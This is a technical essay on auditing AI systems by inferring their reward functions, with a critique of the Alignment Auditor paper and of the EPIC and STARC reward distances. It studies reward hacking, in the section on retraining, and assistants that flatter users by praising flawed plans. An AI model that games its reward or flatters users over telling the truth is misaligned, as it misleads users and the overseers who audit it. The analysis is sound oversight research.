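Armstrong and Mindermann hope that preferences can still be inferred from enough data and a few assumptions about planners and rewards. People must already share such assumptions, which do not come from observation alone, because they routinely agree about what others want and when others have made a mistake. For example, assuming that an agent usually does better than chance by its own standards would exclude the anti-rational planner. It would also exclude the planner with zero reward, since no action can then be better than another.

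This assumption is easier to check for a trained model than for a person. An auditor can ask the model in a neutral setting whether the business plan is flawed, then ask the same model again as a user who is proud of the plan. If the model identifies the flaw only in the neutral setting, ignorance is a poor explanation for its praise to the proud user. The auditor can repeat this thousands of times without the model remembering earlier attempts. But the check assumes that the model tries to answer well in the neutral setting, which is itself an assumption about its aims.

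Training gives another reason to expect competence, since it favours policies that score well. But the auditor cannot assume that the model is competently pursuing the training reward, because that is what the audit is testing. Armstrong and Mindermann reject a similar assumption about people, that their apparent biases are efficient ways of pursuing evolution's goals. Human goals differ from evolution's, and the agent that learned to follow its partner through the coloured spheres was not pursuing its training reward either.

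Access to a model's internals could also help tell apart objectives that fit the same behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if Bob has exactly two tens. She calls, matching his bet. She may want the money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Or she may want Bob to win, in which case she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens and calls if her estimated chance of winning is below one half. Her call fits both explanations, but her decision procedure would distinguish them. An auditor with white-box access to a model can look for such differences more directly than a neuroscientist can in a brain, but has to establish what the internal quantities represent.

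In other ways, the assumptions are harder to justify for a model than for a person. People can use their own experience to judge which human errors are natural, but that experience is a poor guide to the errors of a system that might respond to "6 + 2" by asking what 6 is. It is reasonable to assume that a model does better than chance on tasks like those in training, but the detailed models of behaviour that inverse reinforcement learning needs are much harder to defend.

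### When the behavioural model is wrong

An auditor's behavioural model will never be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error affects the result. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the auditor assumes perfect optimality, any departure from it can lead to a reward function with the wrong optimal policies. Assuming Boltzmann rationality instead still leads to a reward function with the right optimal policies if the agent takes each available action at least sometimes and the best ones most often.

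A systematic mistake violates that condition. If a helpful assistant praises most bad plans because it misjudges them, an auditor who assumes its errors are random will infer that it prefers to praise bad plans. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only that the inferred objective has the right optimal policies. To rank all policies correctly, the auditor must be right about everything except the noise level β.

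Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how large the errors can be using a form of STARC, the distance that Patel and colleagues used. It is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. For any behavioural model in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can produce a distance close to 1.

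Two Boltzmann-rational agents with opposite reward functions will act almost at random if both reward functions are scaled down close to zero, so their policies will be nearly identical. Excluding small rewards does not solve this problem, because reward shaping can add large numbers to a reward function without changing behaviour.

Errors about the discount rate can be just as damaging. In the coding example, let Φ be −100 in the state where the tests exist. Writing tests now earns −90 and submitting afterwards earns 105. At a discount rate of 0.9, testing first is worth 4.5, still the better choice. At 0.89, it is worth −90 + 0.89 × 105 = 3.45, so submitting at once, for 4, is better. Suppose the agent's real discount rate is 0.89 and its real rewards are the original ones, which still favour testing. An auditor who assumes 0.9 could choose the shaped rewards, which fit the observed behaviour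 but favour submitting at once at the agent's real discount rate. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5 in almost any environment. The same is true of errors about the probabilities of each action's outcomes.

These are worst cases, and they may require rewards as contrived as the −90 and 105. An auditor could exclude such rewards in advance, but might exclude the true one too. There is also some evidence that typical errors are less severe. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that, in experiments by Chan and others, wrong behavioural models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. For single responses there are no later rewards to discount, so an error about the discount rate has no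 effect.

Discounting may matter a great deal for agents that work on long tasks, and the usual formula for it may be wrong. Psychological experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefits one step later give 30. With k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home, worth 0. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

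What the agent does depends on how it handles this reversal. A resolute agent keeps to its original plan and exercises. A naive one joins and then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees the reversal and never joins. All three have the same rewards and discounting, but an auditor who does not know how each one plans could easily infer different aims from their behaviour.

Even an auditor who knows the planner and the discount function exactly may be unable to identify an agent's objective from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment with a fixed limit on its length, some reward functions produce identical behaviour in a hyperbolic agent but have different optimal policies under ordinary discounting. The only exception is when both forms of discounting give the same weight to a reward one step away. It is unclear which discount function, if any, describes a language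 model. An agent that starts a long task and abandons it halfway may therefore have the objective its developer specified but be a naive planner.

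## Estimating a distribution over reward functions

When several reward functions fit a model's behaviour, an auditor can estimate how probable each one is. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it on the agent's actions. The width of the resulting posterior should show how much uncertainty about the reward function remains.

### From actions to a posterior

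Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), introduce the method with an agent that moves between four states. In state s₁, its preferred action leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. An agent that keeps taking this action might value any of the three states, so a method that returns a single reward function has to select one without enough evidence to rule out the others.

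Bayesian methods for estimating the reward function assume that the agent is trying to maximise its total reward (rather than exploring) and that its policy does not change over time. Given the reward function R, each action is then a separate piece of evidence. Its probability usually comes from Boltzmann rationality, where a parameter α replaces β and expresses the auditor's confidence in the agent's competence. Multiplying the probabilities of all the actions gives the likelihood, and multiplying that by the prior gives the posterior, up to a constant.

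In the coding example, testing first was worth 4.5 to the agent and submitting at once was worth 4. With α = 1, this agent tests first 62 per cent of the time, while an agent with a constant reward does so 50 per cent of the time. If the agent tests first ten times in a row, the likelihood ratio is about 9 in favour of the first reward function over the constant one. With α = 2, the same ten actions give a ratio of about 45. An auditor who overestimates the agent's competence will therefore be too confident about its objective.

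The prior can encode knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer without such knowledge, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior peaked at zero when most states probably have negligible rewards. For adventure games, they built a prior in which similar states tend to have similar rewards, since whether a door is locked hardly affects the reward once the player has the treasure.

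Ramachandran and Amir also prove that Ng and Russell's original algorithm is a special case of their approach. When the agent's policy is optimal and fully known, the algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior. They prefer the average of the posterior, because the posterior usually has several peaks and the highest one may not be typical. They prove that an apprentice who wants to do well under the unknown reward should act as if the average were the true reward.

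The average is less useful to an auditor. In the four-state example, it would place a moderate value on s₁, s₂ and s₃, even if the agent's reward comes from only one of them. To predict what the agent will do when its circumstances change, an auditor needs the separate possible reward functions.

### Sampling and approximation

No simple formula gives the posterior, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it. Their algorithm starts at a random reward function and repeatedly tries a small change. It always keeps a change that makes the reward function more probable, and sometimes keeps one that makes it less probable. In the long run, it spends time on each reward function in proportion to that function's posterior probability. In randomly generated environments with 10 to 1,000 states, the average of the samples was substantially closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's estimate.

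Most of the computation goes into working out how an agent with each candidate reward would behave, which may take thousands of rounds of planning. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) avoid most of this work by sampling the action values Q and calculating the rewards from them. The difficulty disappears for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because with no later steps, the value of a response is its reward.

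Variational inference is usually faster than sampling. It approximates the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions, so it misses any feature of the posterior that the family cannot represent. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticise an earlier variational method for tying its rewards to a single estimate of the action values, which made its posterior much too narrow. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports trying a variational method to decide which observations to collect next, finding its uncertainty estimates unreliable, and using sampling instead.

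### How the Alignment Auditor works

The Alignment Auditor, the Bayesian audit by Bou and colleagues, uses the same kind of reward as Joselowitz and colleagues. It is a weighted sum of numbers that a language model's network computes from the response o, and only the weights θ are unknown:

R(o) = θ · φ(o).

The researchers averaged these features over the response, standardised each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training data, and then kept them fixed. The prior gives each weight an independent normal distribution centred on zero.

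For each prompt, o⁺ is the trained model's response and o⁻ is the baseline's. If Δφ = φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻), the Bradley–Terry model of preferences gives the probability of preferring o⁺ as

P(o⁺ ≻ o⁻ | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ · Δφ)).

With α = 1, a response that scores 1 point higher wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins 95 per cent of the time.

The method counts the trained model's response as preferred without anyone comparing the two responses. The formula is better justified by assuming that the trained model is the policy that training with a KL penalty would ideally produce. If an auditor has one response from each model and does not know which is which, Bayes' rule then gives exactly this probability that o⁺ came from the trained model, with α = 1/β. Contrastive IRL uses the same calculation with several baseline responses instead of one.

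Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior with a distribution q that gives each weight its own mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² and treats the weights as independent. This is called a mean-field approximation. They adjust the means and variances to maximise

E_q[log P(data | θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term is higher when weights drawn from q fit the pairs well, and the second penalises q for moving away from the prior. At each of 3,000 steps, the algorithm draws a set of weights from q, tests it on 256 pairs and nudges q's means and variances to improve the total.

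The researchers split the pairs into five equal rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. After each round they record the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, a measure of the posterior's volume. In a mean-field approximation, the log-determinant is the sum of ln σᵢ² over all the weights. They interpret a steady fall as evidence that the data are removing ambiguity about the reward, and any rise as a sign of conflicting data or a badly specified reward.

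The final check is to retrain the baseline model with the posterior mean as its reward. The audit counts as successful if the retrained model behaves like one trained on the true reward.

### Noise and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is noisy or because the auditor does not know the reward. More data can reduce only the second kind of uncertainty. The Alignment Auditor separates them with an identity from information theory:

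H(y) = E_q[H(y | θ)] + I(θ; y).

Here y is the outcome of a comparison and H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term on the right is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that would remain on average if the auditor knew θ. The second term, the mutual information, is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that learning θ would remove.

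Suppose two reward functions are equally probable. If both give response A a 50 per cent chance of being preferred to B, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and all of it is noise. If one gives A a 99 per cent chance and the other gives it 1 per cent, the overall chance is still 50 per cent and the total is still 1 bit. But someone who knew the right reward function would have only 0.08 bits of uncertainty left. The other 0.92 bits come from not knowing which function is right, which the auditor could settle by collecting more evidence.

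### Results on toxicity and helpfulness

The main experiments used six models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families. The researchers trained each one to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. On a set of high-risk prompts, the baselines wrote toxic text about 12 to 26 per cent of the time, and most of the trained models did so no more than 2 per cent of the time. The researchers then tried to recover the reward from short continuations of about 20 tokens. Later experiments added an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a second task, with an existing reward model for helpfulness as the true reward.

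| | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.752 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 0.729 |
| AUC for single responses | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Calibration error for single responses | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.071 |

Pairwise accuracy is how often the recovered reward scores the trained model's response above the baseline's. Perfect accuracy may be impossible, because when both models write something harmless, their responses may be indistinguishable. AUC is the probability that the reward ranks a random good response above a random bad one, and guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. The larger model made the toxicity reward considerably easier to recover but made almost no difference for helpfulness, which is closer to the objectives a developer would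 want to audit.

The paper also presents its pairwise predictions as well calibrated, which is hard to reconcile with their accuracy. It reports a Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, of 0.053 for the 1B model on toxicity pairs. A prediction that favours the wrong response has a squared error of at least 0.25, so a reward that gets 24.8 per cent of pairs wrong should have a Brier score of at least 0.062. The two figures therefore cannot describe the same predictions and outcomes. Bou and colleagues rescaled the probabilities before measuring calibration, which may explain the discrepancy, but then the calibration figures are little evidence of how well calibrated the posterior itself is. By the third round the median entropy of the pairwise predictions had fallen almost to zero, so at least half of them were close to certain, although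 the model still ranked about a quarter of the pairs wrongly.

### Planted keywords

To test whether the posterior could identify unreliable inputs, the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the affected responses. Using the variance of the reward, they achieved an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88. The AUC was about 0.63 to 0.70 with the average reward and about 0.55 to 0.58 with a toxicity classifier's score, which was barely better than guessing.

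The toxicity score is a weak competitor, since nobody designed it to notice irrelevant keywords. A simple test for unusual text would be a fairer comparison, and it would probably do well, because in a mean-field posterior the variance of the reward is

Var[R(o)] = Σ σᵢ² · φᵢ(o)².

The features are standardised, so φᵢ(o) measures how far the response is from average on feature i. If the σᵢ² are roughly equal, the variance is roughly proportional to the squared distance from an average response. The paper's results fit this explanation, since the variance had a correlation of 0.989 with the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how unusual a data point is compared with the training data.

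A warning about unusual inputs is still useful, because the recovered reward is less trustworthy on them. But the variance formula does not contain the estimated weights μ, so high variance does not show that the recovered reward, or the model, relies on the keyword.

### Retraining on the recovered reward

When Bou and colleagues retrained Llama-3.2-1B on the reward from round one, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing nonsense, such as "Edit. And". The rewards from rounds two to five produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

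This is the most persuasive experiment in the paper, because reward hacking is easy to miss in accuracy figures but obvious in the text. It does not show that the posterior's width was informative, because retraining used only the posterior's average. The round-one average came from a fifth of the pairs, so a method that made a single estimate without a measure of uncertainty might also have failed in that round and succeeded with more data.

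### Why the posterior has to shrink

Bou and colleagues report that the log-determinant fell in every round, and describe this as direct evidence that ambiguity was decreasing. But in their algorithm, the log-determinant would fall whatever the data were. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to σᵢ² to zero gives

1/σᵢ² (new) = 1/σᵢ² (old) + α² Σ E_q[p(1 − p)] · (Δφᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the pairs in the round and p is the predicted probability that o⁺ is preferred. Nothing in the last term can be negative, so once the algorithm has converged, no variance can be larger than it was in the previous round. The warning sign that the researchers propose, a posterior that expands, could only come from incomplete optimisation.

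The posterior can shrink even if the trained model does not differ from its baseline. If the labels were shuffled so that nothing distinguished o⁺ from o⁻, the predicted probabilities would stay near 0.5, where p(1 − p) is largest. The posterior would therefore tend to shrink faster than it does with informative pairs. A narrow posterior centred on zero would then be reasonable, because such a model has no detectable preferences, but the shrinking alone would not be evidence that the audit had found an objective.

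### Two features that always differ together

A posterior can also shrink overall while the most important question stays completely open. Suppose an assistant's reward has two features, correctness with weight θ₁ and agreement with the user with weight θ₂. Both weights have a prior variance of 1. In every prompt that the auditor uses, the user is right, so a correct answer is also an agreeable one and the two features always differ together. Suppose the data add precision (the inverse of the covariance) equal to 10 times the matrix [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. The exact posterior then has

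precision = [[11, 10], [10, 11]], covariance = (1/21) × [[11, −10], [−10, 11]].

The data have greatly reduced uncertainty about the sum of the weights. The variance along (θ₁ + θ₂)/√2 has fallen from 1 to 1/21. The variance along (θ₁ − θ₂)/√2 is still 1, so the auditor has learned nothing about whether the assistant puts more weight on being correct or on being agreeable.

A mean-field approximation cannot represent the correlation between the two weights. According to *Beyond prediction* (2015), when the true posterior is Gaussian, the approximation's variance for each weight is 1 divided by the corresponding diagonal entry of the precision matrix, here 1/11. This is never more than the weight's true variance, here 11/21, and equals it only if the weight is uncorrelated with all the others. Because the approximation treats the weights as independent, its variance along their difference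 is also 1/11, eleven times too small.

The error matters when a user is wrong, because the difference in reward between a frank answer and a flattering one is then θ₁ − θ₂. The data are symmetric in the two weights, so the best estimate of this difference is zero. The probability that it is larger than 1 point in either direction is 48 per cent under the exact posterior, but 2 per cent under the approximation. An auditor relying on the approximation would conclude that the assistant is almost indifferent between honesty and flattery, when it might strongly favour either.

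The approximation also understates how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance of the reward. With α = 1, the frank and flattering answers are equally likely to win a comparison under both posteriors, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Ignorance accounts for 0.22 bits of that under the exact posterior, but only 0.03 under the approximation. Bou and colleagues found high total uncertainty and low mutual information for single responses, and concluded that most of the uncertainty came from the ambiguity of the texts. Their method could have given the same result even if some of the uncertainty had come from ignorance of the reward.

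Mean-field approximations can also overstate uncertainty. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, prove that in linear regression they do so on average for inputs like those in the training data. The same happens in the example, where the approximation gives a variance of 1/11 instead of 1/21 along the sum of the weights. It is too cautious about prompts like those already tested and, in this example, too confident about the prompts that would distinguish the two aims.

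If the auditor collects the data in five equal rounds, the reported variance of each weight falls from 1 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/7, 1/9 and 1/11. The log-determinant falls every round, as it did in the paper, but the actual variance of the difference between the weights does not change. Even an exact log-determinant would fall, from 0 to −3.04, because it combines all directions and the data reduce uncertainty about the sum of the weights.

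Suppose the auditor now adds an equally informative set of prompts in which the user is wrong, so that the features differ in opposite directions. The true variance along the difference falls from 1 to 1/21. The approximation is now exact because the weights are no longer correlated, but its reported variance falls only from 1/11 to 1/21. The reported variance fell much more after the earlier prompts, even though they left open the question that the new prompts answer.

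Nobody has checked how large this error is in the Alignment Auditor, but features taken from inside a language model are unlikely to be independent. The researchers could test it by keeping the correlations. For the same kind of linear reward and Gaussian prior, *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a method that uses the full matrix of second derivatives at the best estimate. Another option is sampling. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), Brown, Coleman and colleagues took five minutes on a laptop to draw 100,000 samples of a reward based on a small set of pretrained features.

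### One round against five

Bou and colleagues support the use of rounds by comparing a single-round run with the five-round procedure on Llama-3.2-1B.

| | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| AUC for single responses | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Mutual information for single responses | 0.127 | 0.068 |

They conclude that updating in sequence effectively eliminates the ambiguity, even though accuracy hardly changes. Under exact Bayesian inference, splitting the data makes no difference. For two batches D₁ and D₂,

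P(θ | D₁, D₂) ∝ P(D₂ | θ) · P(D₁ | θ) · P(θ),

whether the auditor multiplies the terms in one step or two. The benefit must therefore come from something other than the splitting.

The most obvious explanation is the amount of data. The paper does not state how many pairs the single-round run used, but its discussion of retraining uses "single-round inference" to mean the reward from round one, which had a fifth of the pairs. A rough calculation supports this reading. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, so a log-determinant of −196 is about −0.096 per weight. If the prior variances were 1, the data raised the average precision from 1 to about 1.10. Five times as much data would raise it to about 1.50 and lower the log-determinant to about −830, which is not far from −897.

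If the single-round run did use all the pairs, the gap would have to come from the approximation or the optimisation. The five-round procedure had 15,000 optimisation steps in total and the single run presumably had 3,000, so the single run may have stopped too early. Either way, the comparison would not show that working in rounds removes ambiguity.

Updating in rounds can even make the estimates worse when the approximation drops correlations. Suppose that after round one, the best estimate of both θ₁ and θ₂ in the example is 1, and that round two, whose prompts vary only correctness, shows that θ₁ is 2. Because the auditor knows the sum of the weights quite precisely, exact inference lowers the estimate of θ₂ to about 0.09. The mean-field posterior from round one omits that relationship, so the estimate of θ₂ stays at 1 and the auditor wrongly concludes that the assistant values agreement.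 Odgers and colleagues show that a mean-field approximation to a Gaussian posterior gets the averages right when all the data is in one batch. The problem is probably smaller in Bou and colleagues' experiments if each round contained a similar mixture of prompts.

The log-determinant is also a poor way to compare models. On the toxicity task it was −897 for the 1B model and −1,285 for the 8B model, and the researchers interpret the lower value as a sign of a more identifiable reward. But the log-determinant sums over features, and the 8B model has 4,096 of them, twice as many as the 1B model. If the prior variances were 1, the typical variance fell by 35 per cent in the 1B model and by only 27 per cent in the 8B model.

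### A narrow posterior around the wrong reward

Even an exact posterior covers only the reward functions the auditor allowed. Suppose an assistant values agreement, but the auditor's features include response length and not agreement. If agreeable answers tend to be longer, the auditor will infer that the assistant values length. With a hundred times as many pairs, the standard deviation of the weight on length will shrink about tenfold, but the conclusion will be just as wrong. The auditor could discover the mistake by testing short, agreeable answers against long, critical ones, but couldn't tell from the width of the posterior that this test was needed.

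The Alignment Auditor is exposed to this problem because Bou and colleagues define the reward as a function of the response alone. Whether a response agrees with the user also depends on what the user said, so this reward could detect phrases that usually accompany agreement, such as "great idea", but could not represent the aim of agreeing. The method is better suited to toxicity, since a toxic sentence is usually recognisable on its own.

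The researchers acknowledge that a linear reward on fixed features is too restrictive for complex behaviour and poor features can hide the structure of a task. They suggest non-linear rewards, priors under which only a few features matter, and using the uncertainty to choose which data to collect next. They also note that small and medium-sized models, with a classifier in place of human judgement, may not represent the systems people want to audit.

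The researchers knew the true reward in every test and used it to judge whether the audit had worked. Their final check compared retraining on the recovered reward with retraining on the true one, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model could not do. That auditor could only compare the retrained model with the audited model, as Beigi and colleagues did, which is weaker evidence. The choice of task also made success more likely. The researchers had trained the models against toxicity and took their prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text with toxicity scores, so the recovered reward had little to explain except toxicity. An auditor who does not know what training rewarded could not match the prompts to it in this way.

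## Comparing a model's reward with the specified one

An auditor who has inferred a model's reward function must then decide whether it matches the specified one. The two will almost never be identical. Some differences have no effect on behaviour, but others that look small can lead to opposite actions.

### Why comparing the scores fails

Suppose a developer specified the original rewards for the coding agent, with a discount rate of 0.9, and an audit could have recovered either of two alternatives.

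| Move | Specified | Shaped and doubled | Hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit at once | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Write tests | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Submit after testing | 5 | −10 | 5 |

The straight-line distance from the specified reward (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 23.8 for the shaped and doubled reward and 1 for the hasty one. But an agent with the shaped and doubled reward does what the developer wanted, because it gets 18 + 0.9 × (−10) = 9 for testing first and 8 for submitting at once. The hasty agent skips the tests because it gets 5 for submitting at once and only 4.5 for testing first.

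The auditor could instead train a new agent on the inferred reward and watch what it does, but this can hide a real difference between the two rewards, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, while the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Both rank A first, so the error shows only when A is out of reach and the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

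### Removing shaping and scale

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed, compares two reward functions without training an agent. It first replaces each reward with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn at random from distributions the auditor chooses. If shaping raises the potential of state s by 10, it subtracts 10 from every reward for leaving s, and the term −R(s, A, S′) adds the 10 back. The term γR(s′, A, S′) cancels the potential of s′ in the same way, and the last term removes constant shifts. Rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same standard version.

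EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen mixture of moves, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect positive correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. Doubling a reward doesn't change the correlation, so the distance doesn't depend on the scale of either reward.

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, removing shaping means subtracting the average reward for each prompt. Suppose the specified reward gives 2 points for praising a good business plan or criticising a flawed one, and 0 otherwise. The inferred reward gives 12 for praising a good plan and 10 for criticising it, and 3 for praising a flawed plan and 1 for criticising it. After the subtraction, every response scores 1 or −1 under both rewards. The two scores are the same for good plans and opposite for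 flawed ones. If half the plans in the test are flawed, the correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.71. If only 1 per cent are flawed, the correlation is 0.98 and the distance is 0.1, although neither reward has changed.

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward to exploit the EPIC distance's dependence on which transitions are used to compare rewards. In a maze, their reward matched the true one except near a false goal, where it was higher than at the real goal. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was only 0.017 when the transitions came from random exploration, which rarely reached the false goal, and almost zero when they came from an expert's route. When the transitions came from a mixture of both, the distance was 0.40. Agents trained on the designed reward scored −30.4 on average, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

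In the same maze, two rewards recovered by inverse reinforcement learning had distances of 0.57 and 0.78 from the true reward under random exploration. The agents that had learned alongside them scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But agents trained from scratch on the recovered rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7, so an auditor who tested only the original agents would have missed the problem.

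### How much an agent can lose by pursuing the wrong reward

Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that optimises R_B instead of R_A loses, as measured by R_A, at most

16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ).

D is the EPIC distance, and ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards. K must be large enough that no move is more than K times as common under either optimal policy as in the coverage distribution. The bound shrinks to zero as D does, even in environments the auditor has not seen, as long as the coverage distribution includes the moves that matter there.

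The bound is very loose for moderate distances. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount rate is 0.9, an agent's total reward lies between −10 and 10, so it can't lose more than 20. With ‖R_A‖₂ = 1 and a distance of 0.1, the bound is 16 even when K is at its minimum of 1. When K is 2, the bound is 32, which is more than the agent could possibly lose.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that the bound also fails to measure loss relative to the range between the best and worst possible outcomes. For the coding agent, a loss of 0.5 is the whole difference between its best option and its worst, even though it is small compared with the specified rewards of 4 and 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance gives no bound on loss relative to this range, because individual rewards can be enormous while the range is tiny. A small EPIC distance can therefore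 be falsely reassuring. They also show that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment.

Their alternative, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), is a family of distances. One member standardises a reward by calculating

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where S′ is the state that follows and V(s) is the total reward that some fixed policy, such as choosing at random, would expect from state s. The result is how much better each action is than the fixed policy's average. For submitting at once, writing tests and submitting after testing, it is:

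- −0.25, 0.25 and 0 under the specified reward
- −0.5, 0.5 and 0 under the shaped and doubled reward
- 0.25, −0.25 and 0 under the hasty reward

Dividing each list by its Euclidean length makes the shaped and doubled reward identical to the specified one and makes the hasty reward the exact opposite of both. Half the Euclidean distance from the specified reward is then 0 for the shaped and doubled reward and 1 for the hasty one, which reverses the order of the raw scores.

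Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π expects under R₁. If R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂),

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for the environment. This covers any two policies, whereas Gleave and colleagues' bound covers only optimal ones, and training rarely finds an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant: some pair of policies always loses at least that much. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC to within constant factors. Since U can be greater than 1, a distance of 0.1 does not mean a loss of at most 10 per cent.

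In randomly generated environments with 32 states, the STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss over 49,152 pairs of rewards, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. The distance is harder to estimate in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between two equivalent rewards as 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when it should have been 0. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite reward, so the order was right. An auditor could use such estimates to rank candidate rewards, but not to conclude that two rewards match because their estimated distance is below a fixed threshold.

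Unlike EPIC, STARC depends on the environment's probabilities. In the earlier example, bold answers pleased half of an assistant's users, and a reward for pleasing users was indistinguishable from a flat reward for boldness. STARC would put these two rewards at a distance of zero in that example, but not on the website where bold answers please 90 per cent of users. An auditor assessing a new deployment has to recalculate the distance with that deployment's probabilities.

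Sparse data causes problems for both EPIC and STARC. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) note that a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 possible moves between squares, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's averages include unobserved moves, which distort them. STARC requires estimates of the value function V, which can take nearly as much computation as training an agent. V is easier to estimate for a chatbot's single answers, where it is the average reward for the prompt, but an auditor can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

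*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a bound for language models based on how much two rewards differ on the baseline model's responses. The bound's constant depends on how much training can multiply a response's probability. A response that is rare in the baseline model but becomes common through training could therefore matter a great deal while adding almost nothing to the measured difference.

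### A test that does not recover the reward

An auditor may only need to know whether a model is acceptable, which can take far fewer questions than working out its reward. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for the shortest test that separates aligned agents from misaligned ones, and compare it to a driving test. They call a policy π ε-aligned with a reward R if

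V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε in every state s,

where V*(s) is the most total reward that any policy can expect from s under R, and V^π(s) is what π can expect. The hasty coding agent gets 4 where 4.5 was possible, so it is 0.5-aligned. Exact alignment means ε = 0.

The test has to limit the probability that a misaligned agent passes and the probability that an aligned one fails. Unlike the average sensitivity used earlier, these limits apply to every policy under consideration. A test that could not detect one type of misaligned agent would therefore not meet them, even if it detected all the others.

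In a simple example, an agent moves through a grid with two rows and three columns. The top row is white, and the bottom row has a white starting square, a grey square and the goal. Each turn, the agent moves to a neighbouring square or waits, and receives a reward of w if it ends up on a white square or g if it ends up on the grey one. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 0 and ends the task, and there is no discounting. The specification sets w = −1 and g = −5. The total reward is −5 for crossing the grey square and −3 for going round by the top row, so the agent should go round.

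The *consistent reward set* contains every reward under which the specified policy is optimal. The *aligned reward set* contains only rewards whose optimal policies are all optimal under the specification.

| Agent's weights (white, grey) | Consistent? | Aligned? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −20 | Yes | Yes | Goes round |
| −1, −3 | Yes | No | Finds the two routes equally good |
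| 0, 0 | Yes | No | Does not care where it goes |
| −2, −5 | No | No | Crosses the grey square |

It is therefore not enough for a reward to be consistent with good behaviour. An agent with weights of −1 and −3 could go round the grey square in every test and later cross it, even though its reward has not changed.

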